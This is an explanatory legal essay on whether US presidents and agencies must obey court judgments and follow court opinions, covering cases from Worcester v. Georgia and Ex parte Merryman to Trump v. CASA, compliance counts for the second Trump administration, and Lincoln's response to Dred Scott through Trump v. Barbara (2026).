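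The law professors Gary Lawson and Christopher Moore take a middle position, under which the president may refuse only judgments that are clearly wrong. Baude objects that the traditional exceptions concerned a court's authority and procedure rather than the merits of its decision. The position also has a practical difficulty, since a president angry enough to defy a court will rarely doubt that the court was clearly wrong.

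### When the court had no jurisdiction

Baude allows one exception, for judgments issued without jurisdiction. If a federal trial court in California conducted a president's impeachment trial, which the Constitution assigns to the Senate, its judgment would bind nobody. Wilson likewise let a sheriff decide "at his peril" whether a court had jurisdiction, so a sheriff who decided wrongly would have to answer for it.

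Paulsen replies that a president could avoid any judgment by declaring that a mistaken decision lies outside the judicial power. Baude says that no competent lawyer of the founding period treated jurisdiction that way. But even an honest use of the exception could apply widely today, because modern courts treat many preliminary questions as jurisdictional. One such question is whether Ruiz suffered an injury that entitled her to sue, so a president who thought she had not could call the judgment void.

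Much depends on who decides whether the court had jurisdiction. Under *Durfee v. Duke* (1963), a court's finding that it has jurisdiction is conclusive if the parties fully and fairly litigated the question. The director had the chance to argue that Ruiz was uninjured, so he would have to obey under that rule. Baude tentatively doubts that the rule should govern the president, because under the older law a court could not gain jurisdiction by wrongly claiming it. If he is right, the exception is much larger than his California example suggests.

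### *Worcester v. Georgia*: an order to a state court

People often cite Andrew Jackson as the president who defied the Supreme Court, in the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived in Cherokee territory without the licence Georgia required. A Georgia court sentenced Worcester to four years' hard labour. In March 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and reversed the conviction.

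The Court addressed its order to the Georgia court that had convicted Worcester. The federal government was not a party, and the order did not require Jackson to do anything. The Georgia court ignored it, and the justices would not sit again until 1833. Worcester stayed in prison until January of that year, when he gave up the case and the governor released him.

Jackson supposedly said, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it." No record of the remark survives from 1832. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley printed it in 1864, relying on a former congressman's recollection. Better evidence is Jackson's private letter of 7 April 1832, quoted by Baude and colleagues, in which he wrote that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia yield. He was plainly unwilling to help, but he had not refused an order. It is harder to say whether he had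 a duty to help. Madison wrote in an 1809 letter that a statute required him to carry out such decrees against opposition, and Baude leaves open how much force a president must supply.

### *Ex parte Merryman*: a general refuses a writ

Paulsen's one true example comes from the first weeks of the Civil War. Lincoln had authorised the army to suspend *habeas corpus*, the procedure by which a judge orders a jailer to produce a prisoner and justify holding him. In May 1861 soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland secessionist, and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander to bring Merryman to court. The commander declined, citing the president's authority. Taney sent a marshal to arrest the commander for contempt, but the marshal could not get past the gate.

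Taney then wrote an opinion in *Ex parte Merryman* holding that only Congress may suspend habeas corpus and that Merryman was entitled to go free. Baude describes this as an order to release him, but the opinion ends more cautiously. Taney directed the clerk to send Lincoln a copy and left the president to decide how to make people respect the court's process. A general acting on Lincoln's authority had openly refused a writ, but Taney never issued an order to Lincoln himself.

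Lincoln defended the suspension of habeas corpus in a message to Congress on 4 July. He asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted so that he could avoid violating that one. He then denied having violated it. The Constitution permits suspension during a rebellion when public safety requires it, but does not specify who may order it. Lincoln argued that a rebellion might prevent Congress from meeting. He did not explain why the army could ignore a judge who disagreed.

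His attorney general, Edward Bates, tried to do so the next day. Bates accepted that a judgment binds the parties to a case, but he argued that the president was immune from such orders and his officers shared that immunity. He also argued that suspension was a political question outside the courts' power, and that Taney could issue the writ only to review an earlier court proceeding, when there had been none.

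Baude reads all three arguments as claims that Taney lacked jurisdiction, which would make *Merryman* a poor precedent for refusing a judgment merely because it is wrong. He concedes that Bates's case had serious weaknesses. The Supreme Court had long since held an officer liable for an illegal act done on the president's orders, and the only sign of a formal suspension was a letter to the army. *Merryman* also shows how easily a president can recast a dispute about the merits as an objection to jurisdiction. The dispute was over whether Lincoln could suspend habeas corpus, and Bates answered that courts could not decide that.

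### Roosevelt prepares to lose the Gold Clause cases

In 1933 Congress cancelled gold clauses, which were promises in bonds and other contracts to pay in gold coin or its equivalent. The next January, Franklin Roosevelt cut the dollar's gold content from 25.8 grains to about 15.24 grains (15 5/21, to be exact). John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond from the First World War that promised payment in gold dollars of the old weight. In *Perry v. United States* he asked for enough new dollars to match that weight:

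$10,000 × 25.8 ÷ 15 5/21 = $16,931.25

The Treasury offered him $10,000 in paper money, which left $6,931.25 in dispute. The sum was small, but applying the same calculation to every debt with a gold clause would have increased those debts by 69 per cent in the middle of the Depression.

Roosevelt expected to lose. The political scientist Keith Whittington recalls in *Is Donald Trump a Reconstructive President?* (Goldsmith and Whittington, 2025) that Roosevelt prepared a speech announcing that he would not comply with the judgment. He believed that compliance would cause an economic crisis, and that he had a higher obligation to prevent one.

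Baude (2013), in *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis*, finds most of the plan lawful. A judgment for Perry would have settled only his claim, so other bondholders would have had to sue separately. The government planned to answer those suits with *sovereign immunity*, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. The speech quoted Lincoln on *Dred Scott*. Roosevelt could have paid Perry $16,931.25 and fought everyone else, which would have been a refusal to extend a precedent. Refusing to pay Perry would have been a refusal to obey a judgment. Baude does not know which he would have done. He sees no obvious jurisdictional basis for the 90-day moratorium on bond payments that Roosevelt also planned.

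Roosevelt never had to decide whether to obey, because the government won. On 18 February 1935 the Court upheld the cancellation of gold clauses in private contracts. In *Perry*, eight of the nine justices thought that Congress could not cancel the government's own promise to pay in gold, but a majority held that Perry had lost nothing. The law now barred him from holding gold coin or selling it abroad, so he could not have profited from its higher price. The $10,000 he was offered in paper bought as much as $10,000 in the coin he could lawfully have received. Congress later withdrew the government's consent to further suits of this kind.

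Baude and colleagues note that several rulings in Roosevelt's favour may partly reflect the judges' belief that he would not have obeyed a ruling against him. If so, presidents have been less willing to obey courts than the small number of defied judgments suggests, because courts sometimes avoided issuing orders that a president might defy.

### Nixon hands over the tapes

Richard Nixon had stronger personal reasons than Roosevelt to refuse. A prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in had subpoenaed recordings of his White House conversations. Fallon recalls in *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* that Nixon's lawyer at first gave unclear answers about whether the president would obey an order to produce them. On 24 July 1974 the Court ruled against Nixon without dissent in *United States v. Nixon*. Nixon handed over the tapes, which showed that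 he had joined in the cover-up, and resigned on 9 August.

Harry Truman had also obeyed in 1952, when the Court ended his seizure of the country's steel mills, although he denounced the ruling in private. Truman's and Nixon's compliance doesn't prove that either man felt legally bound. The House was already considering Nixon's impeachment, and defiance would probably have made his removal more certain. Still, he complied with an order that helped end his presidency. Jack Goldsmith writes in *Can Trump Defy the Supreme Court?* (Executive Functions, 2025) that no president has ever defied a Supreme Court judgment. *Merryman* and *Worcester* are consistent with this claim, because Taney acted alone in *Merryman* and the order in *Worcester* went to Georgia.

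### How often agencies disobey

The record in the lower courts is much less consistent. A judge can hold a disobedient official in *contempt*. Civil contempt uses fines or jail to make him comply, while criminal contempt punishes him for disobeying. Baude and colleagues explain that both are weak against a determined executive. Judges normally refer criminal contempt to federal prosecutors, who work for the president, and the president can pardon anyone convicted. If a judge tries civil penalties, a higher court may back down.

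Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor, studied the history of such cases in a 2018 article on federal agencies and contempt. He found the government's compliance "imperfect and fraught", especially when a court ordered an agency to take an action rather than stop one. Agencies would often ask the court for more time repeatedly, and judges would often relent. Agencies nearly always complied in the end, according to Goldsmith's summary. The agencies Parrillo described bargained slowly, but they accepted the court's authority.

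Since January 2025, several organisations have tried to measure the second Trump administration's compliance with court rulings. According to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*, a Washington Post analysis by Justin Jouvenal, published on 21 July 2025, covered 337 lawsuits, 165 of which had produced substantive rulings against the administration by mid-July. The Post counted accusations of defying or frustrating the courts, whether or not a judge had upheld them.

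The Associated Press (2026) used a stricter test, counting only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* (2026) explains that AP reporters began with cases that watchdog groups had compiled, added others from news reports and checked those against court records. A third count, in Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*, covers cases in which courts expressed concern about noncompliance.

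| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, to mid-July 2025 | Accusations of defying or frustrating the court | 57 of 165 lawsuits with adverse rulings (35%) |
| Associated Press, first 15 months | District judges' rulings that the administration was violating an order | 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions |
| Just Security, fourth edition | Courts' concerns about noncompliance | 34 cases, plus at least 740 immigration detention cases |

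The drop from 35 per cent to about 12 per cent mostly reflects the stricter test, so it doesn't show that compliance improved. Even the lower figure is far above the recent norm. Legal scholars and former judges told the Associated Press that they could recall at most a few violations in a four-year term under other recent presidents.

The administration's defenders point out that higher courts often took its side. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or did both. That is good evidence that some of the orders were mistaken or too broad, but it doesn't excuse disobedience. Under the rule in the Birmingham case, a party has to obey even a mistaken order until a court lifts it.

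### What the Trump administration has claimed

In its formal statements, the administration has not claimed the power Paulsen attributes to the president. A Justice Department official wrote in July 2025 that the administration "has always complied with all court orders". Baude and colleagues call this a gross overstatement, but also read it as a concession that open defiance would be improper. In court, government lawyers have generally argued about what an order meant or whom it covered, or have relied on favourable appellate rulings.

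Statements outside court have gone further. Vice President JD Vance has suggested that the president could ignore court orders. A White House spokeswoman, after calling some district court rulings "unlawful", promised only to comply with "lawful court rulings". This could mean that the administration will obey rulings until a higher court reverses them, in which case the word "lawful" is redundant, or that it will decide for itself which rulings are lawful, which is Paulsen's position.

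Most of the documented disputes involve narrow readings of court orders or delay in complying with them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an order to "facilitate" the release of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to a prison in El Salvador. Officials repeatedly said he was not coming back, and government lawyers read "facilitate" as requiring little more than removing domestic obstacles to his return. In June the government brought him back to face criminal charges.

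In October a judge found that the Department of Homeland Security was flouting his order not to make disaster relief conditional on states' cooperation on immigration. The department had kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the order, a move the judge called "ham-handed".

Sometimes the government failed to act on a court's order. In January 2026 Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota ordered immigration officials to give a detained man a bond hearing within seven days or release him. After nine days they had done neither. *When the Courts Cannot Enforce* (DeRouen, 2026) reports that Schiltz wrote that the order was one of dozens that officials had recently failed to follow, despite assuring him that they recognised their duty to comply.

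The administration came closest to claiming a right to disregard a ruling during another dispute over bond. In December 2025, Judge Sunshine Sykes of California rejected its policy of detaining immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official insisted that her ruling was not binding, and the government kept denying bond around the country. In March, an appeals court blocked her follow-up order, holding that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring hearings nationwide.

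The administration has been more careful with the Supreme Court. Balkinization's *No Appeal No Compliance No Remedy* (2025) reports that when a district judge blocked the deployment of the National Guard to Portland, Oregon, in October 2025, prominent supporters urged Trump to ignore the order, but the administration appealed. That December the Supreme Court left a similar order in force, and the administration withdrew its domestic deployments. Goldsmith notes in Executive Functions' *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court* that the administration also complied when the Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, although the president was "apoplectic" about the decision.

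## Working out whom a lower court's order protects

An official who wants to obey the courts must know whom a ruling covers. Suppose Ana Ruiz has won her case against the leaflet law, but only in the district court so far. The director of the Park Service should start with the order, not the opinion behind it. The order names Ruiz, so his rangers may not enforce the law against her in any national park. Next he should check whether the judge certified a *class*, a defined group whom Ruiz represents, and whether Ben Cole belongs to it. He should also check whether the order expressly protects other people, whether the judge set aside a Park Service regulation altogether, and whether a higher court has stayed any of this. If none of these checks shows that Cole is covered, the ruling neither protects him nor gives him a precedent to rely on.

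Until June 2025 many judges believed they could also issue a universal injunction, which would bar the director from fining anyone under the leaflet law. People often call such orders "nationwide", but the Supreme Court explained in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) why that name is misleading. Ruiz's ordinary injunction already protects her in Oregon, and a universal injunction would protect Cole there too.

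### Why judges issued more of them

Some scholars date the first universal injunction to 1963, while the law professor Mila Sohoni points to possible examples as early as 1913. One study cited in *CASA* found about 127 between 1963 and 2023, 96 of them under the four presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. The Congressional Research Service counted about 25 more in the first 100 days of Donald Trump's second term. By 15 May 2025, Solicitor General John Sauer put that term's total at 40, with 35 from five judicial districts.

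Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a reason for the growth during that day's argument, according to the Supreme Court's transcript. Presidents of both parties struggle to get laws through Congress, so they stretch the powers they already have, and courts often find that they have gone too far. Sauer replied that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal had provoked equally passionate lawsuits without universal injunctions. Between 1935 and 1937, judges issued about 1,600 separate injunctions against a single farm-processing tax, each protecting the people who had sued. Sauer's example is compatible with Kavanaugh's explanation, which accounts for the number of disputes, but it shows that judges could have responded to them with narrower orders.

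Supporters of universal injunctions point to people like Cole, who have the same right as Ruiz but may have no lawyer. If a ruling protects only the plaintiffs, the government can keep fining everyone else during the years a case may take to reach the Supreme Court. The government will treat two people who hand out the same leaflet on the same day differently because one sued. Courts must also hear the same dispute repeatedly. Delay matters most when a later ruling cannot undo the harm, as when the government deports someone.

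Opponents of universal injunctions object that plaintiffs can shop for a sympathetic judge and need to win only once, while the government has to win every time. If the government has an 80 per cent chance of winning in each of ten courts, and the results are independent, its chance of winning all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The government also rushes to higher courts for emergency relief from these injunctions, so judges decide hard questions quickly and with little information. The Biden administration made similar complaints when judges blocked its policies.

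### What the Court decided in *CASA*

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order denying citizenship to children born in the United States if the father is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and the mother is in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In 1898 the Supreme Court held that this clause covered a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents. District courts in Maryland, Washington and Massachusetts found the order probably unlawful and barred the government from applying it to anyone. The government asked the Supreme Court to limit the injunctions to the plaintiffs, but did not ask it to decide whether the order was lawful.

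On 27 June the Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relies on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts power over suits "in equity", the branch of English law from which injunctions come. A 1999 precedent limits that power to the kinds of remedy that equity courts traditionally gave at the country's founding. Barrett found that English courts of the time gave remedies only to the parties. The plaintiffs compared universal injunctions to the *bill of peace*, which let a court settle a claim shared by a group, such as a lord's dispute with his tenants. She answered that such groups were small and cohesive, and that the result bound every member, win or lose. In her view, the bill of peace became the modern class action.

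Critics have attacked both the history and the choice of statute. Just Security (2025) reports Jack Goldsmith's objection that Congress gave the lower courts lasting power over federal-law cases like this one in 1875, not 1789. By then some state courts were blocking unlawful taxes for whole communities at one taxpayer's request. But the article cites a 1932 decision that applied the 1789 standard to a federal-law case, so the later date might not have changed the result. Its better objection is that the justices themselves, in 2017, left in place part of an injunction against Trump's travel ban that protected people who had not sued.

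The majority in *CASA* interpreted a statute, the Judiciary Act, so Congress could try to authorise universal injunctions. The majority did not decide whether Article III would forbid them. It held only that the government was *likely* to be right about the Act, but a lower court that treated the Act's meaning as an open question would probably be reversed quickly.

### How far "complete relief" can reach

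The majority let courts give plaintiffs complete relief, even when that also benefits other people. If a woman sues a neighbour who plays loud music all night, the judge can order the neighbour to turn it down, and everyone else on the street will sleep better too. Barrett thought a pregnant plaintiff would get complete relief from an order recognising her own child's citizenship, and that protecting other children would give her nothing more.

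The claim by the states that had sued was harder to assess. They argued that because children move across state lines, having different rules in different states would force the suing states to check the immigration status of every child's parents before paying federally funded benefits. The government suggested narrower orders, such as one requiring it to treat the affected children as eligible for those benefits. Barrett left the lower courts to decide whether any narrower order would work.

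Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, warned judges in a separate opinion that they may grant no more than complete relief and need not always grant that much. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas, worried that states suing on behalf of their residents, or judges certifying classes too readily, would in effect bring back universal injunctions. Kavanaugh was less troubled by broad relief itself. He thought major federal policies often need one nationwide answer while litigation continues, and that the Supreme Court should usually supply it.

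Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She conceded that there may be good reasons to avoid universal injunctions when a legal question is reasonably open, but she thought this executive order was patently unconstitutional. A court, she argued, could hardly harm the government by making it keep following settled law. She also criticized the majority for treating equity as if it could not change after 1789.

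Jackson went further in her own dissent, arguing that courts must be able to order the executive to follow the law in its dealings with everyone. Barrett accused her of giving a district judge's opinion the force of a judgment. Barrett suggested that, on this view, if a judge in Alaska held a criminal law unconstitutional, prosecutors in Maryland would have to stop using it. Jackson denied that an opinion alone has such force, and her argument was about what a judge may put in an order. But she also made the broader claim that the executive must not keep doing to others what a court has found unlawful. That claim would protect Cole after a single district court's ruling, whereas most supremacists ask officials to defer only to the Supreme Court.

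### Sauer's promise and footnote 18

*CASA* raised the question of whether the Supreme Court itself could protect people who had not sued. Sotomayor noted that the Judiciary Act governs the Court's equity powers too, so it might be unable to protect them even after a final ruling. At the argument, Sauer told her that the Court could set a nationwide precedent and that anyone harmed by a violation could get a separate judgment. Without some further assurance, hundreds of thousands of families might have needed their own judgments.

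Sauer gave that assurance by promising to respect the Court's opinions as well as its judgments. In its written application, the government had said only that it could not "successfully enforce" a policy against anyone once the Court had held it unconstitutional, because courts follow precedent. Even a departmentalist can accept that as a prediction about what courts will do. At oral argument, Sauer went further and promised that the executive itself would follow the precedent, and when Barrett asked whether he was hedging, he said no.

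He hedged about the appeals courts when Barrett asked what the government would do if the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held the citizenship order unconstitutional that week. "Generally, we follow that," he answered, and he would not drop the "generally". Executive Functions points out that the written application had described a published appeals-court opinion as controlling throughout its circuit.

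Sotomayor feared that the government would ignore an unfavourable opinion. Barrett replied in footnote 18 of her opinion that the Solicitor General had promised the government would respect "both the judgments and the opinions of this Court". Sotomayor called the majority's confidence a leap of faith.

Goldsmith thinks the footnote is very important. In *The Clear Winner in Trump v. CASA* (Executive Functions, 2025), he writes that, as far as he can tell, the Court had never stated in its official reports that it expected the executive to comply with both its judgments and its opinions. *Cooper v. Aaron* concerned state officials, and Richard Nixon's lawyer had hedged even about obeying a judgment. Goldsmith compares the result to *Marbury* because the president won the case, but the Court gained a promise that was more valuable to it than the lower courts' injunctions. His later *Harvard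 Law Review* essay, *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy* (2025), calls the pledge historic.

Other commentators saw a defeat for the courts. The journalist Charlie Savage wrote that the ruling had weakened the courts as a check on the president, and Ruth Marcus made a similar argument. Goldsmith answers that this is true only of the lower courts. Just Security uses the promise against the majority's reasoning, arguing that if the government would obey a Supreme Court ruling against it in every case, and was almost certain to lose, then narrowing the injunctions could only give it time to apply an unlawful order.

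Footnote 18 records a promise that one lawyer made on the government's behalf, and a later administration could disown it. Goldsmith is right that the promise makes a later retreat more embarrassing, but Barrett does not say in the footnote that the president has a legal duty to follow the Court's opinions. Elsewhere in the opinion, she quotes an earlier decision's statement that a court's judgment, not its opinion, remedies an injury. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court's interim rulings would often serve as precedent "de jure or de facto" (in law or merely in practice). That wording leaves open the main question between supremacists and departmentalists.

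### When an agency won't follow an appeals court

In his hedge, Sauer described an old practice called *non-acquiescence*, in which an agency obeys an appeals court's judgment in the case it lost but refuses to follow the precedent when dealing with other people.

Suppose the Fourth Circuit has ruled for Ruiz, and the Supreme Court has not taken the case. If the director keeps fining people in Oregon, he can say that the Ninth Circuit, which covers Oregon, may read the First Amendment differently. Disagreements between circuits help the Supreme Court choose its cases and see the arguments on each side. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Court gave this as one reason for letting the government relitigate a legal question against a new opponent after losing it once.

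Fining people in Maryland is much harder to defend, because every federal judge there must now rule against the director. He would collect fines only from people who did not sue. The Social Security Administration did something similar in the early 1980s, after the Ninth Circuit held that it could not stop paying someone's disability benefits without evidence that the person's condition had improved. The agency refused to apply the court's decisions to other people in the same states, so only claimants who kept appealing could win their benefits back. Some claimants brought a class action, and in 1984 Congress wrote a medical-improvement standard into the statute.

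Sauer defended the word "generally" by noting that the government sometimes wants an appeals court to overrule an old precedent. That requires a new case, but the agency could contest a single test case and still follow the precedent for everyone else in the circuit. If agencies did this consistently, losing universal injunctions would matter much less, because the first appeals-court ruling would protect everyone in several states.

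### The routes that remain

Class actions are the most direct substitute. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the class must be too large for everyone to join the suit individually, and its members must share a question of law or fact. The people who sue must have claims typical of the class and must represent it adequately. If Ruiz meets these tests on behalf of everyone who hands out leaflets in national parks, Cole gets the benefit of her judgment without hiring a lawyer. If she loses, the judgment generally binds him too. Sauer called this symmetry the crucial difference from a universal injunction.

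Certifying a class can be slow and expensive, and the government can ask an appeals court to review the certification immediately. Sauer hinted at objections the government might raise to a class in the citizenship cases, where some mothers were in the country unlawfully and others had temporary visas. But a judge can sometimes protect people before certifying a class. In May 2025 the Supreme Court temporarily protected a proposed class of immigrants facing deportation, which no court had yet certified.

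States can sometimes get an order that covers people elsewhere if nothing narrower would prevent harm to the states themselves. They must first show *standing*, a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. The government argues that the citizenship claims belong to the children, and that any cost to the states is speculative or results from their own choice to provide benefits.

A third route is the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. If a judge sets aside a Park Service regulation, the director has no regulation left to enforce against Cole. *CASA* expressly left open whether the Act allows this, although courts have long assumed that it does. A judge cannot use the Act to set aside an Act of Congress, or a president's order, since a president is not an agency. But agencies usually have to issue rules or guidance before they can carry out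 a president's order, and challengers can contest those. Several departments published guidance on the citizenship order in July 2025.

Class actions have had mixed results since then. The New Hampshire case over the citizenship order reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Barbara*. Judge Sykes had also certified a nationwide class in the dispute over bond hearings, but her follow-up order did not survive appeal. An appeals court can therefore still reject the scope of a remedy after a judge certifies a nationwide class.

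### One child, from February to August 2025

Suppose a girl was born in Houston on 1 March 2025 to a mother with a student visa and a father who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Texas has not challenged the citizenship order. Her parents have not sued, and they do not belong to an organisation that has.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Did an order protect her? |
|---|---|---|
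| 5 February | A Maryland judge barred the government from applying the citizenship order to anyone | Yes, from birth |
| 27 June | The Supreme Court narrowed the universal injunctions but delayed the order's ban on citizenship documents for 30 days | Yes, through the delay |
| 10 July | A New Hampshire judge certified a class of affected children born on or after 20 February, but paused his injunction for seven days | Yes, but still through the delay |
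| 17 July | The New Hampshire injunction took effect | Yes, as a member of the class |
| 23 and 25 July | The Ninth Circuit and a Massachusetts judge kept universal injunctions in place to protect the states that had sued | Yes, through the class and the states' injunctions |
| 27 July | The Supreme Court's delay ended | Yes, through the same orders |
| 7 August | The Maryland judge issued a second class-wide injunction | Yes, now through two class orders as well |

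She was always protected, but for 20 days after *CASA* the only order she could safely rely on was the Supreme Court's own delay. That delay covered only the section of Trump's order that barred officials from issuing or accepting citizenship documents. It looks very much like a universal injunction, because it protected her even though she was not a party to any case. If the New Hampshire judge had refused to certify a class, by the end of July the child would have depended on injunctions that other states had won to protect their own budgets.

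### Whether a losing government would appeal

Kagan asked Sauer why a government that kept losing would ever ask the Supreme Court to rule on the citizenship order itself. She told him that in the government's position, "there is no way I'd approach the Supreme Court". The government would have to treat the winning plaintiffs' children as citizens, but could keep applying the order to everyone else. The winners would normally have nothing to appeal, so the Court might never hear the case.

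Sauer suggested that a person could bring a new case if the government treated them contrary to an appeals court's precedent. Kagan replied that this person would win too, leaving the same problem. When Gorsuch asked whether the government would seek Supreme Court review if it lost in an appeals court, Sauer answered, "yes, absolutely".

The government did not appeal the New Hampshire injunction during the seven-day pause, but it later took the case to the Supreme Court. Kagan was imagining a government whose losses protected only a few families, so this later step does not refute her. By August 2025, the class orders and the states' injunctions had blocked the citizenship order for practically everyone it covered, and the government needed a higher court's help to enforce it.

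The dispute over bond hearings is closer to her example, because the government kept applying its policy after losing before Judge Sykes. But the government also appealed, so the dispute does not show that it was trying to keep the question from higher courts.

Kagan's worry remains serious where no judge will certify a class, no state has standing and there is no agency rule to set aside. Kavanaugh's hope that the Supreme Court will step in early does not solve the problem, because a losing party must first ask it to. Some plaintiff will probably lose and appeal if a policy's legality is debatable, but if the policy is so clearly illegal that every plaintiff wins, only the government can bring the case to the Court.

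## Obeying the judgment while contesting the opinion

A government that loses in the Supreme Court cannot appeal, but leaders who still think the Court misread the Constitution can invoke the judgment–precedent distinction. This is the claim that officials must obey a judgment in its own case but need not adopt its reasoning elsewhere. The director of the Park Service would then leave Ana Ruiz alone but keep fining Ben Cole until he won his own case. Abraham Lincoln made the best-known defence of this position after the Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Another dispute about citizenship tested it in 2026, although this time the president said he was applying the Court's decision.

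### What *Dred Scott* decided

Dred Scott was an enslaved man whose owner, an army surgeon, took him from Missouri to the free state of Illinois and then to Fort Snelling, in what is now Minnesota. Congress had banned slavery in that region in 1820 as part of the Missouri Compromise. Back in Missouri, Scott sued for his freedom in federal court. He relied on the court's power to hear disputes between citizens of different states, so he could sue there only if he was a citizen.

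In March 1857 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two against Dred Scott. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that no descendant of enslaved people could be a US citizen. He also held that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories, so Scott's time at Fort Snelling had not freed him. Taney admitted that Black Americans were born in the country and owed it allegiance. The Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) points out that these were the precise criteria for citizenship at common law.

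The judgment in Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857) ended Scott's lawsuit and left him enslaved until a new owner freed him that May. But the Court's opinion denied national citizenship to free Black Americans everywhere and declared unconstitutional the new Republican Party's central policy of keeping slavery out of the territories.

### Lincoln accepts the judgment and fights the rule

Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, argued in June 1857 that anyone who resisted the Court's final decision was attacking republican government. Lincoln replied in Springfield on 26 June that a judicial decision both settles the case before the court and indicates to the public how courts will decide similar cases later. He would not resist *Dred Scott* as the settlement of that case. But he said the Court had often overruled its own decisions, and he would do what he could to have it overrule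 this one.

Lincoln made his position more specific when he ran against Douglas for the Senate in 1858. In Chicago that July, he said that if he were in Congress, he would vote to ban slavery in a new territory despite the Dred Scott decision. At their debate in Quincy in October, he promised that Republicans would not use mob action to free Scott, or a thousand other people if the Court held them to be slaves. He said they opposed the decision only as "a political rule" that would bind voters, members of Congress and the president.

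Douglas professed to accept the decision entirely, yet in his Freeport debate with Lincoln he argued that settlers could still keep slavery out of a territory by refusing to pass the local police laws that slaveholders depended on. Lincoln considered this worse than his own position, because Douglas conceded that slaveholders had a constitutional right and then invited officials sworn to the Constitution to make it worthless. Lincoln had a point, since a politician who claims to accept a ruling can frustrate it as thoroughly as one who openly rejects it.

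In his First Inaugural Address, on 4 March 1861, Lincoln conceded that the Court's decisions bind the parties and deserve "very high respect and consideration" from the other branches in similar cases. He argued that a mistaken judgment was tolerable because its harm was limited to one case and the Court might overrule it. But he warned that if the Court could irrevocably fix national policy on vital questions the moment it decided an ordinary lawsuit, the people would "have ceased to be their own rulers".

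### When a decision counts as settled

Lincoln accepted that some precedents bind officials. In Springfield he said that the Court's constitutional decisions, once "fully settled", should control the general policy of the country until the people amended the Constitution, and that going beyond that would be revolution.

He then said that a decision would count as settled if the justices were unanimous and showed no apparent partisan bias, if it matched what lawyers expected and what the branches of government had steadily done, and if it did not rest on false claims about history. A decision that lacked some of these qualities could still become settled if the Court kept reaffirming it for years. Refusing to accept a settled decision as a precedent might be "factious, nay, even revolutionary".

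*Dred Scott* failed all of Lincoln's tests. All seven justices in the majority were Democrats. Congress had restricted slavery in the territories since its first session, in 1789. Taney claimed that Black Americans were not among the people who made the Constitution, but Justice Benjamin Curtis showed in dissent that free Black men could vote in five of the states when they ratified it. Lincoln repeated Curtis's evidence in his speech.

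These tests make Lincoln less of a departmentalist than Andrew Jackson, who let each officer support the Constitution as he understood it. Other people can check the results of most of Lincoln's tests. But he never specified how many tests a decision had to pass, or how many years of reaffirmation were enough, and a president who wants to avoid following a precedent will be the one applying the tests.

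### What Lincoln's government did

In June 1862 Congress banned slavery in every present and future territory, and Lincoln signed the bill. The law amounted to an open rejection of Taney's holding. The ban had little immediate effect, because the 1860 census had counted only a few dozen enslaved people in the organised western territories. The Supreme Court never ruled on it before the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery nationwide in 1865.

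Attorney General Edward Bates was more cautious that November. The Treasury had asked him whether a free Black man could command a ship in the coastal trade, a post reserved for citizens. Bates did not object to the *Dred Scott* judgment, but argued that it decided only that a man of Scott's description could not sue as a citizen of Missouri, and that Taney's remarks on other subjects had no authority. He concluded that everyone born in the country is presumed to be a citizen, "without any reference to race or color". The only exceptions were a small class, such as the children of foreign ministers.

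Bates's reading was too narrow to be convincing, since Taney had plainly meant to exclude all descendants of enslaved people. But it allowed the government to recognise Black sailors as citizens without saying the Court was wrong.

The majority in *Barbara* calls Attorney General Bates's advice a "landmark opinion" that "sought to displace *Dred Scott*", and uses it as evidence of what the Fourteenth Amendment means. Five justices relied on legal advice that contradicted a precedent of their own Court while that precedent still stood. They cited Bates for his account of the law, not to approve of departmentalism. But a supremacist who thinks that all the Court's reasoning binds every official would have to say that Bates should never have given this advice.

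### The Court decides *Trump v. Barbara*

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, overturned *Dred Scott* by giving citizenship to everyone born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Donald Trump's 2025 citizenship order, at issue in *CASA*, excluded children whose parents were in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. On 30 June 2026 the Court held that these children are citizens at birth.

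Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson. He began with English common law, under which a child born in the king's territory and under his protection became his subject. A foreign mother could land in Britain, give birth and leave the next day, and the child would still be a British subject. The exceptions covered places the king did not control, such as a castle in enemy hands, and the families of ambassadors, whom the law treated as if they had never left home. American lawyers added an exception for the Indian tribes, which governed their own people.

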